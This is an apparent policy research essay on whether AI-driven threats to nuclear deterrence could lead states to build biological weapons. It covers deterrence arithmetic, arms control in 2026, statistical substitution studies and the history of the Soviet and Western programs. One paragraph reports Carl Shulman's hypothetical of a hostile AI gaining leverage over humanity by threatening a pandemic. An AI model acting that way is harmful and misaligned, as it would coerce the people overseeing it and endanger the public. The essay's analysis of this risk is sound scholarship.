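A threatened government may become frightened long before p reaches 0.1. It can't see its rival's estimate of p, and a rival that wrongly believed it could win would be as dangerous as one that was right. The government also has to plan ahead. Suppose its military planners put p at 0.5 and expect it to fall by 0.08 a year. Deterrence would fail in five years, so a replacement deterrent that took six years to build would be a year late even if work started immediately. A crisis could also raise B, because a rival that expected to be attacked anyway would gain more by striking first. If B rose to 400, deterrence would fail as soon as p dropped below 0.4.

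Leaders would make these judgments with poor information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so countries are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Even countable weapons caused false alarms during the Cold War. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans believed the Soviet Union had large leads that turned out not to exist.

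Governments can also underestimate a real danger. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt when its submarines became easier to track. Whether a government looks for another weapon depends on how vulnerable it thinks its nuclear forces are, not on whether a counterforce strike would actually work. The studies by Stefanick, Sanchez and MacDonald are reassuring about real vulnerability, but they can prevent a biological weapons program only if frightened leaders believe them.

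Winter-Levy and Pimpale both expect governments that doubt their nuclear deterrents to enlarge their arsenals. Winter-Levy adds that they may disperse their missiles and build decoys, and Pimpale adds that they may rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. These measures would compete with biological weapons for money and attention. Pimpale's longer essay lists biological weapons among possible counters, as "doomsday weapons". Whether they could replace a nuclear deterrent is a separate question.

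### What the threatened governments say

There is little public evidence that Russia, China or North Korea fears AI in this way. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when the last US-Russian nuclear treaty expired in February 2026, the Russian Foreign Ministry said Moscow was ready to take "decisive military-technical measures" against additional threats. Those threats could include a rival's AI, but the wording doesn't single it out. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the state outlet Sputnik, reports a Russian expert's more conventional concern about growing European military power. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but he was talking about power in general.

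China's public statements are mostly about the size of its nuclear arsenal. Its foreign ministry says China's nuclear forces are on a "totally different scale" from those of the United States and Russia (quoted in Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023. Fear of a disarming strike could explain that growth, but so could a desire for status or for more leverage over Taiwan.

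The closest thing to direct evidence concerns submarines. Stefanick reports that Chinese and Russian sources openly discuss technology for protecting nearby waters from undersea threats, though he cautions against reading the Chinese technical papers as statements of naval policy. These sources show concern about submarines being found, but that concern long predates modern AI.

North Korea may have the most to fear from better missile defense because its arsenal is small. Neither North Korea nor China seems to have clearly said in public that AI threatens its own deterrent. Their silence is weak evidence of confidence, since a government that doubted its deterrent would have good reason to hide those doubts.

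### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Governments now have fewer ways to get reassurance about each other's nuclear forces. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. The treaty had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

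The New START treaty had already weakened. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits, and later offered to observe them for another year. Trump turned the offer down and called for a better treaty. His administration insists on including China, which refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage.

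American and Russian negotiators discussed the problem in Abu Dhabi that same week, and the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to begin talks quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was still no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

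On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin held an unprecedented three-way meeting in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but set out no steps toward limiting those weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's statement did, however, omit China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the promised dialogue "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the three countries, Britain and France have had a forum for such discussions since 2010 without tangible results.

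A replacement for New START would make warhead numbers more predictable, but New START never limited the surveillance satellites, interceptors or computing power that could make a counterforce strike possible. Pimpale suggests that a new agreement could limit all three, but sees little chance that the leading country would sign it, since only the trailing country would gain.

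## Whether biological weapons could replace a threatened nuclear deterrent

A government that loses confidence in its nuclear forces will want another way to deter its rival from attacking, and a weapon it acquires for this purpose is a substitute deterrent. Biological weapons would be hard to use this way because a weapon deters only people who know about it, and a BWC member has to hide any biological weapon it builds. They might still appeal to such a government because they could in principle kill enormous numbers of people, and a rival that can find missile trucks and submarines may be unable to find a laboratory.

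Several writers think biological weapons can't replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Howard (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons are the Only Weapons Suitable for Strategic Deterrence by Punishment*, argues that no other weapon of mass destruction has the capability and credibility that strategic deterrence requires. When Baum proposed replacing nuclear weapons with biological ones, a reply on the website Transcend objected that weapons that might kill similar numbers of people don't necessarily have the same political effects.

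Before Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, he thought them of limited use in battle and unreliable as strategic deterrents, according to *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, an essay by the political scientist Yelena Biberman. He also expected that giving them up would blunt criticism of the tear gas and herbicides American forces were using in Vietnam. But Nixon could rely on a nuclear arsenal that nobody threatened to disarm. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, a doctoral dissertation on chemical and biological weapons programs, reports that the United States judged nuclear weapons sufficient both for strategic deterrence and for deterring biological attacks. A government that no longer trusted its nuclear weapons could not reason the same way.

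### Revealing or concealing

*The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (Biberman, 2021) argues that a government with engineered biological weapons gains by concealing them if it wants to use them in a surprise attack, but would likely reveal them if it needs to deter an enemy. A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent needs to deter, so by Biberman's reasoning it should eventually tell its rival what it has.

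Governments have almost never announced a biological deterrent. Cross and Carus think that past programs were almost certainly not motivated by a wish to send political signals. This record may be a poor guide to what a government seeking a deterrent would do, since most programs founded after the Second World War were meant for assassination and their owners had no reason to advertise them.

An announcement might not convince anyone either. Cross and Carus point out that a nuclear test visibly demonstrates capability. A government can't publicly demonstrate a contagious weapon without causing the disaster it is threatening, and a government with no program could make the same announcement. The rival would therefore have to consider that the announcement might be a bluff, especially if it came during a crisis.

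Biberman argues in her later essay that genetic weapons would be nearly impossible to deter, because they could take countless forms, their use might go unnoticed, and they might never be traced to their source. These properties are much more useful to an attacker than to a government that wants to deter one. Being untraceable has no special value in retaliation, since a country that had just carried out a disarming strike would have a good idea who caused an epidemic that followed. Keeping the program secret protects the weapon from such a strike, but it also leaves the rival unsure that there is anything to fear.

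### The rival's calculation

Nuclear deterrence held as long as p × C > B: the chance of retaliation times its cost had to exceed the attacker's gain. A biological threat adds a second term:

p × C + q × D > B

Here q is the probability the rival assigns to the biological weapon existing, working and being used, and D is the damage the rival expects from it. Suppose B is 100 and C is 1,000, as before, and better surveillance has reduced p to 0.05. Nuclear retaliation then contributes 50, so the biological threat must add more than 50 for the total to exceed B. If D is 600, q must be above about 0.083.

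That threshold is harder to meet than it may look, because q is the product of three separate, uncertain probabilities. The table uses invented numbers to show how the result depends on what the rival knows and how it responds.

| Situation | Exists × works × would be used | q | D | Expected cost of attacking | B | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program is secret and unsuspected | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.009 | 600 | 55 | 100 | No |
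| The program is secret, but the rival is nearly sure of it | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.081 | 600 | 99 | 100 | Just short |
| The government announces the weapon and says when it would use it | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.144 | 600 | 136 | 100 | Yes |
| The same announcement makes the rival keener to attack | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.144 | 600 | 136 | 150 | No |
| The same announcement, but the rival has strong health defenses | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.144 | 200 | 79 | 100 | No |

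A biological weapons program that stays secret adds almost nothing to deterrence. Disclosing it can restore deterrence, but can also give the rival a new reason to attack, which is to destroy the program before it grows. Poor Toulabi lists preventive attack among the reasons a state might decide against such weapons. A rival that is close to being able to disarm a nuclear power would be well placed to attack laboratories too, and could use the disclosure to justify the attack publicly. Even a suspected program can provoke an attack. Iraq's suspected weapons programs were the principal rationale for the American-led invasion of 2003, and inspectors afterwards found no such programs under way. Iraq's hidden biological weapons in 1991 are a closer historical test of whether a threat of this kind can deter.

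The formula leaves out sanctions because they hurt the weapon's owner, not the rival. But they do affect whether disclosing the weapon is worthwhile. A country that trades heavily could lose a great deal by admitting to a biological weapon, while one already under heavy sanctions would lose less.

The second row is the most troubling because it resembles the position of Russia and North Korea. American officials who believe the State Department's accusations think it very likely that the weapon exists. Those governments may therefore get part of the deterrent effect without facing all the consequences of disclosure. It remains uncertain whether the weapons would work and whether anyone would order their use. A government in this position might expand its program and let its rival's intelligence services notice, which would be a quieter signal than an announcement. Neither Biberman nor Cross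 and Carus propose this, and it would be dangerous because the rival might interpret the expansion as preparation for an attack.

The formula also treats the nuclear and biological threats as independent, but one attack might remove both. An attack that killed the leaders or cut their communications might leave nobody able to order either kind of retaliation.

### Delay, blowback and health defenses

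Poor Toulabi also considers biological weapons unreliable deterrents because their effects are delayed and unpredictable, and because a successful large-scale attack depends on secrecy, which conflicts with making a clear threat beforehand.

The delay before a biological weapon takes effect matters less for punishment than for defense. A submarine captain might retaliate days after an attack, and that prospect would still deter. But an epidemic can't stop an invasion that is already under way, and the delay gives the victim time to close borders, isolate the sick and distribute treatment. Biological weapons also can't destroy buildings or equipment, so a government could not use them to disable the satellites, interceptors or data centers that made it feel vulnerable.

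The effect of unpredictability on deterrence is less certain. A rival that can't rule out a catastrophe might be more cautious than one facing a known and limited loss. Thomas Schelling and other nuclear strategists emphasized threats that leave something to chance. But a leader weighing a large military gain this week against a possible epidemic next year may discount the epidemic.

A contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it, which makes the threat less believable while the government still has a population and economy to protect. The threat becomes more believable if the government expects to be overthrown anyway. Nuclear threats deter even though carrying one out may bring destruction in return. But a nuclear power can usually choose its targets, while a contagious disease could kill the user's own people and allies even if the enemy didn't retaliate. An organism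 that didn't spread from person to person would avoid this problem and add little to the risk of a pandemic, but doing damage on a nuclear scale with it would take a large military effort that a rival would be more likely to notice.

The rival can also reduce D. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), proposes that the United States deter biological attacks by making adversaries less confident that an attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. Its measures include monitoring wastewater, sequencing pathogens across a network of laboratories, and preparing to develop and produce medicines. The report addresses biological misuse in general, but the same measures would weaken a substitute deterrent. In the last row of the table, cutting D from 600 to 200 is enough to make deterrence fail.

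Defenses against biological weapons would probably favor the country that leads in AI, if AI also speeds up the development of vaccines and treatments. The weaker state's biological threat would then lose value at the same time as its nuclear one. If a disease spread to both countries, a poor state that released it might suffer more than its better-prepared enemy. However, no country's defenses are complete, and even a well-prepared one would suffer if its trading partners collapsed.

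Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, has made an argument that supports the opposite view. He suggested that a hostile AI too weak to defeat humanity by force might gain leverage by threatening a pandemic. He wasn't discussing states, but part of his reasoning applies to them too. A weaker party doesn't need to be able to win if it can make defeating it too damaging for its opponent.

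Other parts of Shulman's case don't carry over from an AI system to a state. An AI system can't catch the disease, has no population to lose and has not signed the BWC. A state has ministers, generals and scientists whose families would be at risk, and some of them might reveal the plan or refuse an order to release the pathogen. Shulman's case therefore applies best to a ruler who is isolated, close to losing power and indifferent to the deaths of his own citizens. Few governments have such a ruler, though a rival might not be sure which ones do.

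### Statistical studies of substitution

The theory that governments treat biological and chemical weapons as a cheap replacement for nuclear ones, usually called the "poor man's atomic bomb", is much older than the rivalry over AI. Horowitz and Narang (2014) tested it statistically in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, using data on which countries were pursuing or possessed each type of weapon in each year from 1945 to 2000. The data cover up to 187 countries and more than 7,000 country-years.

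The study used hazard models, which estimate how likely a country is to start pursuing a weapon in a given period if it has not already done so. The results are reported as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a factor is associated with a doubling of that likelihood, and a ratio of 0.5 with a halving. One set of models included only the three types of weapon, and a second set also accounted for wealth, land borders, nuclear-armed allies, treaty membership and domestic unrest.

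Horowitz and Narang found that countries seeking one of these kinds of weapon were generally more likely to seek the others. In the model without the additional factors, a country seeking nuclear weapons was about 2.3 times as likely to start seeking biological ones. But countries that had obtained nuclear weapons almost never began a biological program afterwards, and some gave up the other weapons they had. Horowitz and Narang took this as support for the theory because nuclear weapons seemed to satisfy the demand for the other kinds. If they are right, the demand might return when nuclear weapons lose their value, but their models don't test this inference.

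Poor Toulabi rejects their reading. He notes that five of the nine nuclear-armed states in their data already had biological weapons when they acquired nuclear ones. These states could not start a program they already had, so the fact that they didn't is not evidence that nuclear weapons satisfied their demand for biological ones. He also found that the data file behind the analysis differed from the tables in the published article. Seven countries had different dates, and the file omitted weapons activity by another seven. When he used the published data instead, the effect of nuclear pursuit on biological pursuit shrank to about 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

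He considers the underlying data unreliable in any case. In *The myth of the “poor man's atomic bomb”*, an article that grew out of the dissertation, Poor Toulabi (2023) blames the overestimates that Paxton mentions partly on trust in US government accusations. The overestimates are especially common for poorer countries.

For the dissertation, he built his own dataset and reran the same models. The table compares the results for the start of biological weapons programs.

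| Factor | Horowitz and Narang, as published | Poor Toulabi's retest |
|---|---|---|
| Having nuclear weapons, no other factors included | Close to zero, significant | 0.84, not significant |
| Having nuclear weapons, other factors included | Close to zero, significant | 1.99, not significant |
| Seeking nuclear weapons, no other factors included | 2.26, significant | 2.60, significant |
| Seeking nuclear weapons, other factors included | 1.99, not significant | 1.65, not significant |

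The first two rows support Poor Toulabi's conclusion that owning nuclear weapons does not reduce a country's interest in biological ones. The third row does not fit his summary, which says that neither having nor seeking nuclear weapons has a significant effect. In his simpler model, countries seeking nuclear weapons were 2.6 times as likely to start a biological program, a slightly larger effect than the one he set out to challenge, though it is no longer significant once the model includes other factors. The last figure in the table may be a copying mistake, since the dissertation prints the same number and margin of error for a different factor.

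Both studies rest on very few cases. In Horowitz and Narang's data, only five countries pursued nuclear and biological weapons at the same time, for a total of 60 country-years. Classifying one or two of those countries differently could change the results.

In Poor Toulabi's retest, a country with a nuclear-armed ally was also about 0.4 times as likely to start a biological program as one without. This suggests that a government may not look for its own substitute if a stronger state protects it. BWC members were about 0.2 times as likely as nonmembers to start a program. The treaty may have restrained them, or governments with no interest in biological weapons may have been more likely to join.

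He also compared cases to find the combinations of conditions that preceded each program. Governments that started chemical or biological programs because of a foreign threat rarely faced a nuclear-armed enemy. More often, the enemy had chemical or biological weapons, or stronger conventional forces. The threat from stronger conventional forces is relevant to AI because a country that fell behind in AI might first be at a disadvantage in conventional war. But only the American and Soviet biological programs sought weapons that could kill on a nuclear scale and had the size and skill to build them.

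Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues find in *Who Pursues the Bomb?* that where a leader studied abroad has contrasting effects on the pursuit of nuclear weapons and the pursuit of chemical and biological ones. This is a separate reason not to treat the two kinds as interchangeable, since one would expect the same leaders to want both if the weapons met the same need.

None of these studies measures what a nuclear-armed government does when it stops trusting its deterrent. The closest thing they measure is protection by a nuclear-armed ally, which a government can also lose. As NTI observes, writers have given far less thought to what would discourage states from building biological weapons than to what would discourage them from building nuclear weapons.

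### The other options

A government choosing a substitute deterrent would compare biology with everything else it could do about the same threat.

| Response | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | The attacker has more weapons to find and more missiles to intercept | Costly, and the rival may respond by building more interceptors |
| Mobile or undersea basing | Weapons become harder to locate | Takes years, and better sensors may be the original problem |
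| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack can destroy them | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
| Bargaining | The rival accepts limits or offers assurances | A rival with an overwhelming lead may stop keeping its promises |
| Catching up in AI | The gap that caused the fear closes | Requires chips, engineers or successful theft |
| Sabotage of the rival's AI projects | The gap takes longer to open | May fail or lead to war |
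| Biological weapons | The rival has trouble finding them | Secrecy weakens the threat, and disclosure invites punishment |

The first three responses strengthen a deterrent the rival already believes in. Suppose a state has ten hidden nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is about 10 percent. With twenty weapons, it is about 18 percent. If C is 1,000, the extra ten weapons add about 86 to the attacker's expected loss, almost exactly as much as the announced biological weapon added in the earlier example. The extra nuclear weapons don't violate the BWC, and everyone knows nuclear weapons work. As with submarines, a single breakthrough in sensors would reduce the benefit.

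Launch on warning is probably the fastest remedy for a threatened nuclear deterrent if the state already has missiles and early-warning radars. It is dangerous to everyone, but a government might choose it before biological weapons because its officers already know how to do it. It wouldn't help much against a rival with effective missile defenses.

Bargaining and catching up would address the AI gap itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers both as possible Chinese responses to an American superintelligence project. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to interfere with American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown. The United States might try to reassure China by instructing its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments,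 but Delaney doubts that any such promise would bind a country that had become too powerful to punish.

China could also expect to follow closely behind the United States, particularly if it could steal the trained models. But its shortage of computing power might keep it behind even with the same models, since the United States could run many more copies. The obstacle would be greater for North Korea, which has far less computing power than China.

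### Sabotaging a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will protect themselves by threatening one another's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. If one state tries to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They might covertly degrade a model's training, launch cyberattacks, or physically attack data centers. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try.

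The argument depends on AI projects being easier to sabotage than to protect. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this is already true and that MAIM describes the present situation. They want governments to make the situation more stable by stating clearly how they would escalate, building data centers away from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. The United States seriously considered a similar attack to cripple China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but China tested a bomb in 1964.

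Sabotage has a large advantage over biological weapons as a response to AI rivalry, because it targets the source of the fear, the rival's AI development. It also lets a government start with a small step, such as a cyberattack, and see how the rival reacts. Delaney's list of possible actions, which does not include biological weapons, rises in severity from cyberattacks through unattributed sabotage, the assassination of researchers and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to disable electronics.

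Delaney estimates the chance that the arrangement will work as its proponents expect. He breaks the argument into three steps:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

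Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25. He describes this as the chance that such pressure will slow AI by at least six months. But under his definition of the second step, the first two steps alone imply a delay of that length, and their combined probability is 42 percent. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that sabotage causes a delay and the United States then gives way. He also acknowledges that the steps are not fully independent, because China is less likely to act if it expects fierce retaliation.

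These are one researcher's judgments about sabotage, and the remaining 75 percent is not the chance that China turns to biological weapons. It includes the 30 percent in which China isn't afraid of losing its power and so doesn't need a substitute deterrent. In another 28 percent (0.7 × 0.4), China is afraid but does not manage to delay the American project by six months. These are the cases in which China might turn to other responses, and nearly everything in the table of options would still compete with biological weapons. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, since it can't otherwise compete in AI.

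*Superintelligence Strategy* also distinguishes two advantages AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could overpower its rivals in most ways, but their nuclear weapons would still deter attacks that threatened their survival. Only a "strategic monopoly" would overcome that deterrent. A rival facing subnuclear dominance might feel humiliated and coerced, but it would not need a substitute deterrent, so the case for biological weapons would be much weaker.

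### Biology as an addition

A government could pursue biological weapons alongside the other responses compared so far. A missile submarine costs billions of dollars, and a unit of thirty scientists costs very little by comparison. Leaders frightened enough to build more warheads might also approve a small biological program. The statistical finding that countries seeking nuclear weapons were more likely to seek biological ones is weak, but it fits this possibility better than the idea that one weapon replaces the other.

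A unit of thirty scientists would not be a deterrent, though it might give a government something to reveal or exaggerate later. A program able to threaten a great power would be large, slow to build and easier to discover. Poor Toulabi compares the scientific, financial and organizational barriers to a biological weapon capable of mass casualties with those facing a nuclear program. The small unit could still have an accident.

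Russia has less need than North Korea to substitute biological weapons for nuclear ones. Its nuclear arsenal is so large that more launchers, faster launch procedures or new delivery systems could offset considerable losses. North Korea comes closer to the conditions in which the other options fail. Its arsenal is small, missile defense threatens it first, it can't lead in AI, and sanctions leave it with less to lose if a biological weapons program is exposed. It has a nuclear-armed ally in China, but China may not want to fight on its behalf. However, North Korea would be threatening its enemies with a disease that its own hospitals are much less able to treat than those of South Korea or the United States.

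## What past rivalries and military shocks did to state programs

Governments have felt threatened far more often than they have built biological weapons, so fear alone can't explain these programs. History may show which fears mattered and what other conditions were necessary. Five questions apply to each case: what threat the government perceived, whether it was behind in an important technology, who proposed the program, what alternatives the government had, and what followed. Many of the answers are incomplete because governments hid this work and some destroyed their files.

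### Before and during the Second World War

The Soviet Union founded its program in 1928 without an obvious rival. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that neither Germany nor the United States was then its enemy, and that no other country had such a program. Disease had been the more recent threat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that illness caused more casualties than weapons did in each of the three major wars Russian armies had fought since 1904. German gas attacks had also convinced the Bolsheviks that they needed chemical weapons. One official's efforts seem to have mattered more than any particular enemy. Yakov Fishman, who ran the army's chemical agency, set up a small biological laboratory in Moscow, reported that the weapons were feasible, and got a decree establishing a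 full program.

Scientific discoveries made state biological weapons programs possible but don't explain their timing. *The Role of Scientific Discovery* (Davison, 2005) lists the discoveries between 1876 and 1912 that identified the organisms behind anthrax, cholera, plague and other diseases. Apart from some attempts to infect livestock during the First World War, governments did little with this knowledge until the 1920s and 1930s.

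Japan's program owed most to an army doctor, Ishii Shiro. By most accounts he argued that a weapon terrible enough for the Geneva Protocol to ban must be worth having, and that biological weapons suited a country short of metals. Japan faced the Soviet Union across the border of occupied Manchuria and lagged behind the great powers in heavy industry, so his proposal fit a real insecurity. The motives for Poland's program are harder to establish, and Cross and Carus can't tell whether Poland wanted to match a suspected Soviet program or to prepare for covert resistance against an occupying army.

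Britain is the clearest case of fear leading to a program. In 1934 the journalist Henry Wickham Steed claimed that German agents had secretly tested the spread of bacteria in the Paris Metro and the London Underground. Two years later the government set up a committee on the subject, whose early work was mostly about defense. Paul Fildes, the bacteriologist who led the British work, recalled that the fall of France in June 1940 persuaded Maurice Hankey, the minister responsible, that offensive weapons were the best means of defense. Britain had lost its main ally within weeks and now faced invasion. Because a committee and scientists were already in place, Hankey could act quickly.

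The United States followed in 1942, after Secretary of War Henry Stimson had asked leading scientists for advice. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs* calls it ironic that much of this effort responded to a perceived German threat when Japan was building biological weapons far more actively. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill announced that they would use the weapons only in retaliation, but the United States and Britain went on to accumulate them. Both governments wanted biological weapons because they feared an enemy's biological weapons, a motive that a rival's lead in AI would not create.

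In February 1938, Soviet Marshal Kliment Voroshilov tried to use biological weapons as a public deterrent, declaring that if enemies used gas or bacteria, the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use them too, on the aggressor's own soil. According to Zilinskas, the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion because it wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. Although Germany was rearming and the BWC did not yet exist, the Soviet government valued its reputation more than the threat's deterrent effect.

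### Nuclear powers that gave the weapons up

Cross and Carus name Britain, France and the United States as countries that abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence. In the late 1940s, before Britain had an atomic bomb, its military chiefs gave biological research a priority close to that of atomic research. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and had stopped its offensive biological work by the end of the 1950s. This sequence is what one would expect if nuclear weapons had filled the role intended for biological ones, but tight budgets and disappointing trials could also explain it.

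American interest in biological weapons rose and fell with international tension, even after the country had nuclear weapons. It grew during the Korean War and again early in John F. Kennedy's presidency, when officials wanted weapons for limited wars that would not justify a nuclear strike. Nuclear weapons covered the worst threats but evidently left some reason to want biological weapons for smaller conflicts.

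Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program on November 25, 1969, and the government destroyed its stocks over the next three years. American security was not improving at the time, with the country fighting in Vietnam and the Soviet Union catching up in long-range missiles. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had lobbied for renunciation. He argued that a rich nuclear power gained nothing from showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. He assumed that weaker states had more to gain from biological weapons than strong ones did, so his argument gives little reason to expect restraint from a state that AI has made weaker.

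Britain, France and the United States all trusted their nuclear forces when they gave up biological weapons, so their decisions don't show what a nuclear power would do if it lost that trust.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but drew the opposite conclusion. Leitenberg writes that the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the biological program at the end of 1971, a few months before the BWC opened for signature. Zilinskas dates the decision less precisely, to between 1969 and 1971. The program eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

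Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the Soviet program, recalled that in the late 1960s it was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Many senior officers, like their British and American counterparts, thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Historians have proposed several explanations for why the Soviet officers changed their minds.

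Insecurity is one explanation for the Soviet biological weapons program. Soviet planners regularly compared their country's military, economic and political strength with that of its rivals, which they called assessing the correlation of forces. In the early 1970s the General Staff believed that this comparison heavily favored the United States, which had better missiles, better control of its nuclear forces and a lead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Soviet planners also worried about China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought along their border in 1969, and a Soviet general later recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West.

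The Soviet Union answered the missile gap mainly by building more missiles, and it deceived American planners about how advanced its forces were. It developed biological weapons in addition to these measures. Program scientists interviewed for Zilinskas and Leitenberg's 2012 history guessed that the military would use them against the survivors of a nuclear war or to offset China's larger population. But Leitenberg found that the available delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The weapons were therefore of little use against the Soviet Union's most powerful rival, and they could not deter anyone because the government kept them secret. The Soviet case fits Cross and Carus's description of biological weapons as at best a complement to nuclear ones.

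Soviet scientists' own ambitions explain more. From the 1930s to 1964, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology, just as Western scientists were learning to transfer genes between organisms. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the country to catch up. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the program's first defector, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 arguing that modern biology was vital for weapons. He reportedly modeled it on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin about nuclear weapons.

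Ovchinnikov is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the Central Committee would fund no medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several of his former colleagues thought he had no personal interest in biological weapons and promoted them to gain money and influence for science. He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side of the program since 1954 and needed arguments against officers who wanted to close it. Brezhnev left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defense, so two well-placed advocates could have a lot of influence.

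Ovchinnikov's success in winning Soviet support for a biological weapons program is the best precedent for technological rivalry leading to such weapons. The Soviet Union lagged in biology, which had many uses, its scientists wanted funding, and its generals feared an American surprise. Something similar could happen in a country that lags in AI, where a laboratory director might promise that biology would make up for missing computers. But a biological program was an obvious way for the Soviet Union to catch up in biology, while a country behind in AI would more naturally spend the money on AI.

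### Did Soviet leaders believe the Americans were cheating?

A third explanation is that Soviet leaders expanded the program because they thought Nixon's renunciation was a fraud, a belief American intelligence had encouraged. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological work. After November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was continuing a secret offensive program. White House and CIA officials learned of this only in 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year, shortly before the Soviet decision to expand.

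Historians of the program disagree about the deception's effect, and Leitenberg's own emphasis has varied. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that his 2012 book with Zilinskas concluded that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the book as saying that the deception may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress he believed the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He cited interviews with former officials and the lack of any mention of it in the Central Committee papers he had obtained. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, however, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The false intelligence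 could also have increased anthrax production without causing the decision to break the treaty.

Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official who spent years securing Soviet weapons materials, thinks Soviet leaders were seeking an advantage. In the interview *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he says that Moscow invested more in its biological weapons program "knowing that the United States no longer had one." If he is right, American restraint made the program more tempting.

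Zilinskas helps reconcile some of this evidence. Security officers told scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The heads of the intelligence services could see raw reports and probably knew the American program had ended, but they had no duty to correct everyone below them. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get funding. Officials could therefore win an argument inside the ministry by claiming that the Americans were cheating, even if the people at the top did not believe it. American openness did not end the suspicion either. After visiting a former American weapons site in August 1972, the Soviet health minister complained that his tour had been superficial.

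Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision:

- The old program gave its supporters an institutional base.
- A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Influential scientists lobbied for it.
- The military was already disposed to copy new Western technology.
- The General Staff thought the weapons might help in a war with the United States or China.
- The government expected to keep the program secret.

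Only the fifth motive is directly about insecurity, though the fourth is close to it. Relations with Washington were improving when the leaders approved the program, and Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev may have welcomed it as proof to domestic critics that détente had not made him soft. Zilinskas's ranking of motives is partly guesswork, since the documents remain classified and the scientists he interviewed had not been cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. Insecurity probably made the program easier to approve, but it might never have been proposed without Ovchinnikov and Smirnov.

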